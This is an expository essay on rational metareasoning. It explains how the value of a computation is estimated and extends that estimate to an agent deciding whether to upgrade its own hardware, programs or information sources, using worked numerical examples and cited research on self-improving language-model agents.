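# Estimating the value of computation when the decision is whether to upgrade one's own reasoning

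## What is the value of a computation, and how is it estimated?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. Rational metareasoning, its decision-theoretic form, treats thinking as an action like any other. Thinking takes time and energy, and it is useful only if it improves later choices. For example, a chess player who studies a position for ten more minutes gives up time on the clock for a better chance of a good move. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in decisions from a computation, minus the value of the time and energy it uses.

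Most of the theory deals with single computations, such as one more simulation or one more step of search, by a reasoner whose abilities stay fixed. But an agent may also be able to upgrade its abilities, for example by moving to faster hardware or adopting a better algorithm. An upgrade is a change that lasts beyond the present decision and alters which computations the agent can perform, how fast, or over which hypotheses. Whether to upgrade is itself a metareasoning question, and the natural approach is to estimate the upgrade's value the way one estimates the value of any computation. How far to trust that estimate depends a good deal on how estimates for single computations work.

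### Why a perfect reasoner never needs to compute

Textbook decision theory describes an agent that has a probability for every proposition and a utility for every outcome, and that picks the action with the highest expected utility. The probability axioms require the agent to give every logical truth probability 1, and to treat whatever follows from a belief as at least as probable as the belief itself. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

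The demand looks odd when applied to mathematics. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) starts from an example by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $100. The ideal agent already gives the right digit probability 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. It expects $100 whether or not it calculates first, so it should pay nothing for the calculation. An ordinary person gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten, and so expects $10 from a guess and $100 from knowing the digit. For them the calculation is worth $90 minus its cost, so they should calculate if it costs less than $90 and guess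 if it costs more.

A bounded agent has to treat the result of an unfinished calculation as a random variable, with a probability for each possible value, even when the result is fixed, like a digit of π. Otherwise it can't estimate what the calculation is worth before doing it. Strictly speaking, this violates the axioms of probability, and philosophers still disagree about how to fix the problem. Some keep logical omniscience as a standard for ideal reasoners only, while others weaken the axioms. Work on metareasoning has mostly avoided the dispute by building a small model in which the results of computations behave like draws from a known distribution.

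### From the value of information to the value of computation

The ancestor of VOC is the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966. It is the amount by which a decision maker expects to do better if they learn some fact before they choose, and it sets a ceiling on what they should pay for a test or a survey. The step from there to computation is short, since a finished calculation also tells the agent something it did not know. According to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, James Matheson took this step in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea that year as a way to control search in chess programs. Good also gave the name "Type II rationality" to behaviour that takes the costs of reasoning into account. (Histories differ on the date: Hay and colleagues put the term after 1968, others in 1952.)

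Eric Horvitz came to the problem from medicine, where a slow answer can hurt the patient. His 1987 workshop paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, now available as Horvitz (2013), pointed out that classical rationality assumes enough computation to find the best action. That assumption fails in hard problems with deadlines, because exact probabilistic inference is intractable in the worst case. Horvitz split the value of running a reasoning method into the benefit of better information about the problem and the harm from the reasoning itself, such as the delay or a physician's inability to follow the machine's rationale. When that harm is counted, a rough heuristic can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even for a strict Bayesian.

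Two years later, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) turned this into a procedure in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild distress or respiratory failure, and the doctors must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. Using one needlessly can lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia, but leaving respiratory failure untreated can lead to cardiac arrest. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of failure is above some threshold.

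Suppose a program is computing the probability of failure from a large network of medical variables. Horvitz and colleagues use φ for the probability the program would report if it finished. Until then, it has only a distribution over φ, and if it must recommend an action immediately, it should use the mean of that distribution. To estimate the value of more computation, the program considers each distribution over φ it might have afterwards, finds the value of the best action under each, and averages those values, weighted by how likely each distribution is. It accounts for the harm of delaying treatment and subtracts the expected value of acting now. When no further amount of computation has positive value, the program should stop and recommend an action.

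Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to games in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They derived a formula for the expected value of one step of search and built an Othello program that always took the step with the highest estimate. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions and using the same evaluation function. The formula assumed that each step would be the last before the move, which Russell and Wefald themselves showed to be untenable in general. In this domain at least, the benefit of a crude estimate of VOC outweighed the computation needed to make it.

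### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues state the theory compactly by separating the object-level problem of which action to take in the world from the metalevel problem of which computations to do first. The metalevel problem is a sequential decision problem whose states are the agent's beliefs, given the results of its computations so far. In each state, the agent can either stop or perform another computation. Each computation subtracts c from its utility and moves it to a new belief state with a probability given by its model. If the agent stops, its reward is the highest expected utility of any available action under its current beliefs. The value of a policy for choosing computations is therefore the expected utility of the action finally chosen, minus c times the expected number of computations.

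For a single computation followed at once by action, the value is

VOC = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) ] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost,

where b is the present belief, b′ is the belief after the computation, and U(a) is the utility of action a. In words: average the value of the best action over the beliefs the agent might come to have, then subtract the value of the best action now and the price of the computation. The full definition, which Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, take from Russell and Wefald, lets the agent continue optimally after the first computation and charges it for everything it goes on to do. The one-step version is the myopic estimate, and it can set the value too low, because it sometimes takes several computations to change a decision.

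For example, an agent must choose between two options, each with a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The first option is known to succeed with a frequency of 0.6. The second option's frequency is unknown, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the second option's expected payoff is 0.5. If the agent acts now, it picks the first option and expects a payoff of 0.6.

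The agent can also simulate the second option once, at cost c. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, s successes in n simulations give an option a mean of (s + 1)/(n + 2). A simulated success, which has a probability of one half, raises the second option's mean to 2/3, so the agent switches to it. A failure lowers the mean to 1/3, so the agent stays with the first option, worth 0.6. The expected value after simulating is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6, or about 0.633. This is 0.033 more than the agent would get by choosing the first option immediately, so the simulation is worth 0.033 minus c. The agent should run it if c is 0.01, but should act without simulating if c is 0.05.

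The whole gain comes from the case in which the agent changes its choice. If the known option succeeded with frequency 0.5, the two options would be tied, and a simulation would be worth 0.083 before accounting for the time it takes. If that frequency were 2/3 or more, one simulation could never change the choice and would be worth nothing. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, lists the two cases in which there is no point in computing: when the loss from the time spent exceeds the gain, and when the result cannot make a difference.

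A computation therefore has value only through the choice it serves. Hay and colleagues illustrate this with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of the first or the second at a cost of 0.2 each. If the third option is very poor, examining the first is worth 0.05 after cost, while examining the second loses 0.2, because even its lower value exceeds the first's average. If the third option is instead worth 1, examining the second is worth 0.175 after cost and examining the first is still worth 0.05, so changing the value of an option the agent already knows can change which computation is best.

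The theory also implies, contrary to common sense, that a rational agent can use more resources on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with even odds. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds in favour of the higher frequency and each failure halves them, so after one success and one failure the odds are even again. If each simulation uses few enough resources, the best policy at even odds is to run another, however much the agent has already used. The results may keep cancelling in this way, and the probability of a very long run shrinks exponentially with its length but never reaches zero.

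Programmers often control simulations with methods from bandit theory, which studies how a gambler should choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong problem. The gambler wins or loses real money on every pull and so has reason to avoid machines that look bad. A simulated pull takes the same computation whether the machine is good or bad, so a poor-looking option may deserve a closer look. Bandit methods also don't determine when to stop, whereas a metareasoner has to decide both what to simulate and when to stop.

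### Where the numbers come from

Every estimate above needed a probability for each result that a computation might produce. In the example with two options, the probabilities came from the agent's prior, a uniform distribution over unknown frequencies, and the estimate is sensitive to that prior. If the second option's mean is still 0.5 but the agent is a little surer of it, as if it had already seen one success and one failure, a simulated success raises the mean only to 0.6. That ties the two options, so the simulation is worth nothing. If the agent instead expects frequencies near 0 or 1, with a Beta(½, ½) prior, a success raises the mean to 0.75 and the simulation is worth 0.075. All three agents would make the same choice if they had to act at once, but they value the simulation differently because a success would change their estimates by different amounts.

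A prior can also be wrong. Suppose the agent keeps its uniform prior, but every unknown option actually succeeds half the time. The agent's simulation shows a success in half the cases, and it then switches from an option worth 0.6 to one worth 0.5. On average it loses 0.05, plus the cost of the simulation, on a computation it had valued at 0.033 before cost. Under its own model, an agent can never expect a free computation to make its choices worse, because choosing after seeing the result does at least as well on average as choosing beforehand. Callaway and colleagues note in a footnote that the agent's calculated payoff for stopping matches the true reward on average if its model is unbiased.

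An agent can also estimate the value of more computation from an algorithm's past performance. Horvitz and colleagues timed an algorithm that closes in on a probability from above and below, using a network of 37 intensive-care variables. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, shrinking from 1 to a quarter in 72 seconds. A program can use that record to predict how narrow the gap will be after another minute and work out what the minute is worth. Once the treatment threshold lies outside the bounds, more computing cannot change the recommendation, and in the cases they tried this could happen well before the calculation was complete. However, they measured updates on single pieces of evidence, and the 36-second figure applies to one algorithm on one network and one computer. On a different network, the agent would need a new record or some reason to think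 the old one still applies.

An agent can learn to predict VOC instead of calculating it afresh each time. Callaway and colleagues approximated it by a weighted sum of a few quantities that are easier to compute, and tuned the weights by trial over many simulated decisions. In one test, the agent made a yes-or-no prediction that scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, with up to 29 computations allowed beforehand. The learned policy came within about 5 percent of the best possible policy at every penalty per computation they tried. This is good evidence that a simple predictor can replace an intractable calculation. But the practice and test problems came from the same model, so the result doesn't show how the predictor would do where the model is inaccurate.

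In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of a language model's reasoning. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the model's own log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word). For each question they sampled four chains, kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 63.5 percent accuracy with 146 tokens of output per question, compared with 61.9 percent and 215 tokens for an established method that rewards only correct answers. The score requires the correct answer, so it measures the value of a chain of reasoning after the fact. In use, the model doesn't have the correct answer and relies on what it learned in training,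 which should work best on questions that resemble the training set.

In each case, the estimate is only as good as the agent's model of the computation. This limitation is often tolerable for a familiar computation, because the agent has run it many times and can compare its predictions with the results.

### Human thinking as a case of the same trade-off

Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and colleagues have applied the theory to people, in what they call resource-rational analysis. They work out which way of thinking would best balance the quality of decisions against the time and effort of thinking, for a mind with human limits, and compare it with what people do. Habits of mind that look like errors by the standard of an ideal Bayesian may be sensible ways to save time and effort. An essay published by Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, for whom the right decision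 is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach. The essay's preferred standard is bounded optimality, the property of a program that performs best among all the programs its machine can run.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) illustrates such economies with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves, but the solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves but fit in a short booklet, so the longer solution is better for someone with an ordinary memory.

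Griffiths adds that computer scientists who run short of time can often use more computation, while people are limited to a brain of fixed capacity. The theory so far does not cover how to value an agent's option to add to its own capacity. The earlier estimate for one simulation of the second option involved a single choice and a process whose possible results the agent could list in advance. An upgrade is worthwhile only if its benefits over many later choices exceed its cost, and the agent cannot yet describe most of those choices. The upgrade also changes the process that the agent's model of its own computation was built to predict. It is therefore unclear whether expected improvement minus cost can still be calculated for an upgrade.

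## How can an upgrade be valued in the same terms?

An agent can still calculate expected improvement minus cost for an upgrade, but it has to compare two versions of itself. To value a simulation, it compares choosing now with choosing after the simulation. To value an upgrade, it compares how well it expects to do on all its later problems with the upgrade and without it, and then subtracts the price:

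value of an upgrade = Σ [ E(net value with the upgrade) − E(net value without it) ] − price.

The sum is over the later problems, and net value is the value of a decision minus the value lost by thinking about it. Both versions of the agent keep thinking while it increases net value and then act, so each term of the sum contains the stopping rule for single computations.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives a different reason for this change in what is valued. An agent that looks for the best sequence of computations for every decision may use more computation on the search than the decision is worth. A crude rule for choosing computations often works better in practice, but it is hard to justify if only one decision counts. It makes sense as part of a program that has to handle many different situations during the agent's life. The paper therefore assesses whole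 programs, each running on a given machine in a given environment, and an upgrade changes either the program or the machine.

This makes the estimate harder. The benefit now depends on the horizon, meaning the number of future decisions or predictions over which the upgrade can offset the resources it used. An upgrade may also be hard to reverse, because the new program may overwrite the old one, whereas an agent can ignore the result of a simulation.

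The upgrade may also alter the evaluator, the part of the agent that judges whether results are good. If the old evaluator scores one version of the agent and the new evaluator scores the other, the scores can't be compared, so the agent has to judge both versions by its present standards. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that a limited reasoner may choose to modify itself and, as judged by its original goals, lose much of the value it could have attained.

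### Hardware, programs and outside information

The three kinds of upgrade add value in different ways. More hardware lets the agent do the same computations faster or hold more in memory. A better program gets better results from the same hardware, for example through a better algorithm or a richer set of hypotheses, though a richer set has the drawback that the agent must spread its belief over more possibilities. New outside information, such as a teacher's replies or the results of an experiment, gives the agent answers it did not work out itself.

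Faster hardware and better programs can partly substitute for each other. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine once the problems are complex enough. An agent choosing between a faster processor and a better algorithm can likewise measure the algorithm's advantage by how much faster the processor would have to be to make up for the worse algorithm.

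Unlike a rewrite of its own code, new outside information can enlarge the range of tasks an agent could settle in principle. Lu (2026) explains why in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, using computability theory, which studies what procedures can work out with unlimited time and memory. Lu uses A for the answers available to an agent from outside, and C(A) for the class of yes-or-no tasks that some program could settle with the help of A. If the agent rewrites its own code using only A, every task it can settle afterwards was already in C(A). This holds for any number of rewrites, even if the agent rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting. Another source of answers, E, can enlarge the class, but only to the tasks that some program could settle using A and E together.

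Lu's example is an agent that just forwards questions to E. Connecting it to E can let it settle tasks it could not settle before, without any change to its code. If the agent gets a much better program but no new source, it may perform far better, but C(A) stays the same. Lu calls code and resources "separate coordinates". "Resources" here means answers, not equipment. A faster processor doesn't change C(A), because the class already allows unlimited time.

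Hardware and programs can still be valuable. Lu describes an agent that stores the answers it has worked out in a growing table, so it can answer more and more questions quickly without ever leaving C(A). An agent that does worse the longer it takes would value such a table highly. Lu's theory has no measure of speed or resource use, so the agent can't use it to calculate the table's value, but the theory does identify problems that no amount of computing will help with.

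Suppose someone privately picks heads or tails, and an agent wins 1 if it names the side. Nothing the agent can observe depends on the choice. Its expected payoff from guessing is 0.5, and a faster processor or a cleverer program wouldn't raise it, so both are worth nothing for this problem. A truthful message naming the side would raise the expected payoff to 1, so it is worth 0.5. Lu proves more generally that if two situations look the same to an agent but require different answers, no rule based on its observations gets both right, and the agent needs a further observation that differs between them. An agent that expects a faster processor to help with such problems will overvalue the processor.

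### A model of the rate of reasoning

For the problems that faster reasoning does help with, Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, offer a model simple enough to work through by hand. A complete answer to a problem is worth 1, and the answer available after thinking for time t is worth 1 − exp(−kt). The constant k is the rate at which thinking improves the answer. Delay costs c per unit of time, and working out when to stop takes a small fixed time s. The net value is then

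u(t) = 1 − exp(−kt) − c(t + s).

Each moment of thought adds less than the one before, so the agent should stop when a further moment adds only as much as it costs. This happens at t* = ln(k/c)/k. The answer is then worth 1 − c/k, and the net value is

u* = 1 − c/k − (c/k) ln(k/c) − cs.

If k is no greater than c, thinking never pays and the agent should act at once.

Horvitz and Breese work through a case in which k is 0.1, c is 0.04 and s is 0.01 seconds. The agent should think for 9.16 seconds, which has a net value of 0.23. If each second of delay loses twice as much value, the agent should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

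They then let the agent spend time raising k before it starts on the problem, for instance by reformulating it. They write the new rate as a function of the time spent, K(tₘ), and ask how the agent should divide its time between raising the rate and using it. Suppose one second of preparation raises k from 0.1 to 0.105. By the formula above, this adds about 0.018 to the net value of the problem, but the delay subtracts 0.04, so the agent should skip the preparation. If the higher rate lasts, however, the total gain exceeds the loss from the delay by the third problem. Preparation counts as an upgrade, rather than an ordinary computation, when its effect carries over to the next problem.

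### From one problem to a lifetime

Horvitz and Breese extend the model to everything an agent meets during its life. Let A₁ be the agent with an added capability and A₂ the agent without it. Problems arrive with frequency F over a length of time t, and p(I) describes how likely each problem I is. Each problem has its own k and c, so some are harder or more urgent than others. The capability is worth

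Δv = tF ∫ [ u*(A₁, I) − u*(A₂, I) ] p(I) dI.

The formula multiplies the average gain per problem by the number of problems. The symbol printed inside the brackets is for object-level utility, which counts the worth of the answer but not the cost of delay. The paper's text, however, calls for comprehensive utilities, which subtract that cost. The text is surely right, since otherwise a capability that improved answers by making the agent think far too long would look like a gain.

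Suppose an upgrade must gain 20 units of value to break even, where one complete answer is worth 1. The table applies the formula to several new rates, with c and s as before. Only the first row is Horvitz and Breese's own case. The 20-unit figure and the other rows are additions that use their model.

| Rate k | Best thinking time | Worth of the answer | Net value per problem | Problems needed to repay 20 units |
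|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no upgrade) | 9.16 | 0.60 | 0.23 | – |
| 0.12 | 9.16 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 299 |
| 0.20 | 8.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 82 |
| 0.40 | 5.76 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 46 |

An upgrade that doubles the rate to 0.2 breaks even after 82 problems. If the rate reaches only 0.12, the upgrade breaks even after 299. Over 200 problems, the agent ends up about 29 units ahead in the first case and about 7 units behind in the second. Overestimating the new rate by two thirds can therefore lead the agent to choose an upgrade that leaves it worse off.

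If the printed symbol were taken literally, the doubled rate would gain 0.20 per problem instead of 0.24, and the break-even point would move from 82 problems to 100. Most of the gain comes from better answers, because the faster agent thinks for almost as long as before and gets further. *AgentEvolver* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve through their own work, gives a simpler formula for upgrades that reduce the cost of a task. The net saving after n uses is n(c₀ − c₁) − C, where c₀ and c₁ are the costs per use before and after the upgrade, and C is the cost of development. This formula assumes that the output stays the same, so it leaves out the value of better answers. In the worked example, the faster agent could reach the old answer, worth 0.60, in half the time and save 0.18 per problem, which would put the break-even point at 110 problems. The true figure is 82, because the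 agent would use part of the time it saved to improve its answers.

Horvitz and Breese represent uncertainty about the new rate with a probability distribution. If an agent considers rates of 0.12 and 0.20 equally likely, its expected gain is about 0.156 per problem, so it should expect to break even after 129 problems. Using the average rate, 0.16, would put the break-even point at 118 problems, which is too optimistic because each further increase in k adds less than the last.

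The value of an upgrade also depends on the mix of problems. In this model, doubling the rate is worth most when k is twice c, at 0.25 per problem. On an easy problem with a rate of 1, the agent already does well and gains only 0.07. On a problem with a rate of 0.02, it should act at once with or without the upgrade, so it gains nothing. If half of its later problems are like that, the doubling breaks even after 164 problems instead of 82.

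The lifetime formula also treats later gains as equal to present ones, although Horvitz and Breese note that one can add a discount. If each problem counts one percent less than the one before it, the upgrade to 0.20 needs 170 problems to become worthwhile. The upgrade to 0.12 never becomes worthwhile, because its gains add up to less than 7 units however many problems the agent solves. The formula also assumes that solving one problem has no significant effect on the others. This is doubtful for an agent that learns, since practice might have raised its rate without the upgrade.

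### Choosing among machines

A single rate doesn't capture that two programs may handle different inputs well, or that the agent may be unsure whether either gives the right answer. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) treat the agent as choosing among Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs. For each input, a machine has an output and a complexity, which can stand for running time, memory, program size, or the difficulty of finding the program. The agent's utility depends on both output and complexity, and it chooses the machine with the highest expected utility.

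To make this choice, the agent needs beliefs about how long each machine will run and how good its output will be. Both are mathematical facts, like the digits of π, but Halpern and Pass let the agent be uncertain about them. The agent can assign probability to states in which a machine's running time or output differs from the true one.

In this framework, a faster computer reduces the complexity of running the machines in the set but doesn't change which machines the set contains. Halpern and Pass define the value of a speedup as the best expected utility available with the new complexities minus the best available with the old. A better program may already belong to the set without the agent knowing that it is good, in which case learning this is a form of information. Or it may be new to the agent, in which case the upgrade enlarges the set. Halpern and Pass suggest at the end of their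 paper that the set could grow through additional computation, but they do not develop the idea.

They illustrate the value of learning about a program with an agent that must say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and declining to answer is worth 1. Someone offers to tell the agent which algorithm always answers correctly within its time limit. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, this advice is worth close to 9, because without it the agent can do little better than decline. If the number is drawn uniformly from the range, the advice is worth very little, because few of the numbers are prime and an agent that always answers "not prime" already scores nearly 10 on average.

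Their other main example concerns a secret worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The agent has time to try about a million of the roughly one trillion combinations, so its expected return is less than one dollar. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is certain to open the safe. Those 20 digits are valuable only because they make a computation feasible. Their ordinary value of information is zero, because they tell the agent nothing about the secret itself.

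A faster computer could have had the same effect. Halpern and Pass prove a similar result for zero-knowledge proofs, conversations in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything the listener could not have computed with a limited amount of extra work. Taking part in one is never worth more to the agent than a suitable speedup, provided the agent knows the statement is true, knows what every machine outputs and how much computing it takes, and never prefers more computing to less. So outside information can substitute for hardware when the agent could have produced it alone, but no speedup can replace the message about the hidden heads or tails.

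If the old machines remain available and need no more resources than before, adding new ones can't lower the best expected utility, because the agent can carry on as before. An upgrade that overwrites the old program removes that option. For example, suppose an upgrade has an 80% chance of doubling the earlier agent's rate of 0.1 and a 20% chance of halving it. The upgrade yields a net gain on average after about 103 problems if the agent can go back to the old program as soon as it notices the failure, or after 131 if it can't.

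Switching can take considerable effort even when it is possible. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) give a fuller version of the framework, in which a machine's complexity can include the effort of finding it or switching to it, so a player may reasonably keep a slightly worse strategy. But they also assume that players know how complex every machine is to run, and they don't count the computation players need to work out which machine is best. They consider this appropriate for people with enough experience of all the machines on all the relevant inputs. An agent considering an upgrade usually lacks that experience, and the analysis uses some of its own time and computation. The 2011 version allows for uncertainty about the machines but covers only a single decision, so it needs something like Horvitz and Breese's lifetime formula to account for how often the upgrade will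 be useful.

### What the agent knows and what it has to guess

The agent can measure its present rate from its own record, much as Horvitz and colleagues timed their algorithm on the intensive-care network. It can often estimate the loss from delay using past cases, and if the upgrade is a processor, it can look up the price. It has to guess the new rate and the number and kind of later problems. If it is developing the upgrade itself, it also has to guess the price.

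Experiments on language-model agents show how much these guesses matter. *AgentEvolver* reports the time saved per use by a change to its agent's tools for the game engine Godot, but gives no break-even point because the total resources used in development and the amount of future use are unknown. Leaving it out seems right, because a saving per use shows only that the upgrade would eventually break even if the agent used it often enough and nothing else changed.

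Development cost is easy to underestimate because some attempts fail. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) uses a costly language model to write control programs that robots can then run at very little expense. The seven finished programs cost less than $10 each. Twelve other attempts produced no usable program, and some cost more than $60. With the failures included, the project spent $55 per finished program, compared with $6.69 for the median successful attempt. An agent with this record would underestimate the cost of its next upgrade by a factor of about eight if it considered only its past successes.

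An upgrade that takes a lot of computation can still be reasonable if the agent uses it enough times. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) describes a system that first improves its own procedure for writing skills, which are instructions that help a language model with a type of task. Improving the procedure used about as many tokens as optimizing eleven skills. Spread over the 83 skills that the system then optimized, this added less than 15 percent to the tokens used for each. If the system had needed only five skills, improving the procedure would have used more than twice as many tokens as optimizing all five.

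*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured both accuracy and total token use over a stream of tasks. It compared six methods, using two language models, on 105 programming tasks and 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Each task was scored before the agent could learn from it. One method never changed the agent. Another kept a short note, which the model revised every four tasks based on its failures. Three others searched for better skills or better control code and tested the candidates on earlier tasks. In every setting, these three used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks. The agent with the note was at least as accurate as with any of these three methods and used about two thirds fewer tokens in total. Compared with the unchanged agent, it was 4.7 percentage points more accurate on average and used 3.6 percent more tokens.

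One of their comparisons shows how the value of an upgrade depends on the horizon. With one of the models on the terminal tasks, a search method called Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the tasks themselves, while the agent with the note used 214 million. Their accuracy was similar, at 77.5 and 78.7 percent. But Meta-Harness also used 578 million tokens on its improvements. If it had stopped improving after the 89 tasks and kept saving tokens at the same average rate, it would have needed roughly 1,600 more tasks to bring its total token use down to the other agent's. That may be acceptable for a system that handles thousands of similar tasks, so the result is evidence against these methods for short streams of tasks and weaker evidence against them for long ones.

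Zhang and colleagues also traced what happened to each improvement and found that, among the methods other than the note, between 23.7 and 63.6 percent of the improvement tokens went to changes that no later task used. The remaining tokens cannot all be counted as useful, because the measure records whether a task used a change, not whether the change helped.

The value of an upgrade can depend as much on the kind of problems to come as on their number. Lu tested this on an artificial task in which a learner questions a teacher to discover a rule. The learner's program decides the order of the questions, and Lu measured the share of inputs whose answers the learner could already guarantee, averaged over the course of the questioning. At first, a program that kept revising itself did exactly as well as one that stayed fixed. After Lu changed which inputs were common, the fixed program's average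 in the larger version of the task fell to 9 percent, while the revising program reached 50 percent. A simple rule that worked out a fresh order each time reached 53 percent in about a ninth of the computing time, so even then the agent could get the same benefit without revising its program.

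## Can the value of an upgrade be bounded from below and above?

An agent that can't calculate exactly what an upgrade is worth may still be able to find a lower or upper bound on its value. This is often enough to decide. The agent should upgrade if the lower bound exceeds the value of the resources the upgrade would use, and shouldn't if the upper bound falls short of it. Hay and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds for single computations. An agent can extend both to upgrades, but the lower bound then holds only if the agent correctly predicts its upgraded self, and the upper bound only if the upgrade adds no new actions or hypotheses.

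### The myopic estimate as a floor

The lower bound is the myopic estimate, the one-step version of the value of computation (VOC). It assumes that the next computation will be the last, which Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption. A myopic or "meta-greedy" agent makes this assumption at every step. The agent performs the computation with the highest myopic estimate and acts when no estimate is positive.

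Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic policy computes, the best possible policy computes too. The best policy can always do one computation and then act, so the option to do more can't make the first one less valuable. The best policy may also compute when the myopic policy would stop. But if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further computing could lead to, the best policy also stops now.

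Suppose the known option in the earlier example succeeds with a frequency of 0.7 instead of 0.6, while the unknown option's frequency could still be anything from 0 to 1. One simulated success raises the unknown option's mean from 0.5 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so one simulation can't change the choice. Its myopic value is zero before deducting for the computation used, so a myopic agent takes the known option without simulating.

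Two successes in a row would raise the mean to 0.75, so the agent can simulate once, stop after a failure, and simulate again after a success. The chance of two successes is ½ × 2/3, or one third, and the agent then gains 0.05 by switching, so the plan gains 0.0167 on average before subtracting c for each simulation. The plan uses 1.5 simulations on average, because the agent runs the second only half the time, so it is worthwhile if c is below 0.011. The agent can do slightly better by running a third simulation after two successes, since it would return to the known option if that simulation failed.

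| Plan | Gain before cost | Average number of simulations | Pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate once, then act | 0 | 1 | – |
| Simulate again after a success | 0.0167 | 1.5 | 0.011 |
| Simulate a third time after two successes | 0.025 | 1.83 | 0.0136 |

If c is 0.01, the last plan is the best available and is worth 0.0067 after cost. The myopic estimate for the same first simulation is −0.01.

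Callaway and colleagues describe a more practical problem with the same structure. An emergency manager runs weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, so the manager should evacuate if the probability of serious damage is above 5 percent. That probability starts at 10 percent, and one simulation that shows no serious damage lowers it to exactly 5 percent. The manager is then indifferent, so one simulation is worth nothing. Two such results lower the probability to 3.3 percent, and not evacuating then saves a third of the cost of evacuation on average. The chance of getting both results is about 86 percent, so a pair of simulations is worth 0.285 per city.

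### Perfect information as a ceiling

Under the agent's own model, no series of computations can improve a decision by more than learning the relevant facts exactly. If the agent in the 0.7 example knew the unknown option's frequency, it would switch whenever that frequency was above 0.7. This happens 30 percent of the time, with an average gain of 0.15, so the knowledge is worth 0.045. No plan for simulating the option can gain more than 0.045, even before accounting for the computation it uses.

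Hay and colleagues use the value of perfect information to limit how long an agent should think. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most that value divided by c. An agent that expected to compute more than this would do better by acting at once. If c is 0.01, the limit is 4.5 simulations on average. Their theorem as printed gives a looser limit of 15, because it assumes the agent would know whether each option will succeed this time, not just how often it succeeds. For problems with one known and one unknown option, they also prove that the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is how often the known option succeeds. That limit is 18 here. All of these limits are loose, since the best policy uses 1.83 simulations on average and never more than three.

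An upper bound on the value of further computation can still be a good guide to when to stop. Hay and colleagues derived one that can be calculated without a prior, from the average results so far and the number of simulations behind them. They added it to a Go program, which stopped simulating once the bound fell below a fixed threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64 percent of its games against a version that used a standard bandit method. The advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

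### Carrying the bounds over to upgrades

An upgrade can save thinking time as well as improve decisions, so its ceiling has to allow for both. The most that any upgrade could do is give the agent the right answer to every later problem immediately. Its value is therefore at most

number of later problems × (value of an immediate right answer − present net value) − price.

In Horvitz and Breese's model, the agent with a rate of 0.1 has a net value of 0.23 per problem, out of a possible 1. No upgrade can add more than 0.77 per problem, so an upgrade priced at 20 units needs at least 27 problems to break even, however fast it makes the agent. Doubling the rate took 82 problems to break even. The number of upgrades is also limited, as the number of computations was. Over 200 problems, all upgrades together can gain at most about 153 units, so the agent should expect to buy fewer than eight at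 that price. The agent can calculate this ceiling from its present performance, the value of a right answer and the horizon, without predicting anything about the upgraded reasoner.

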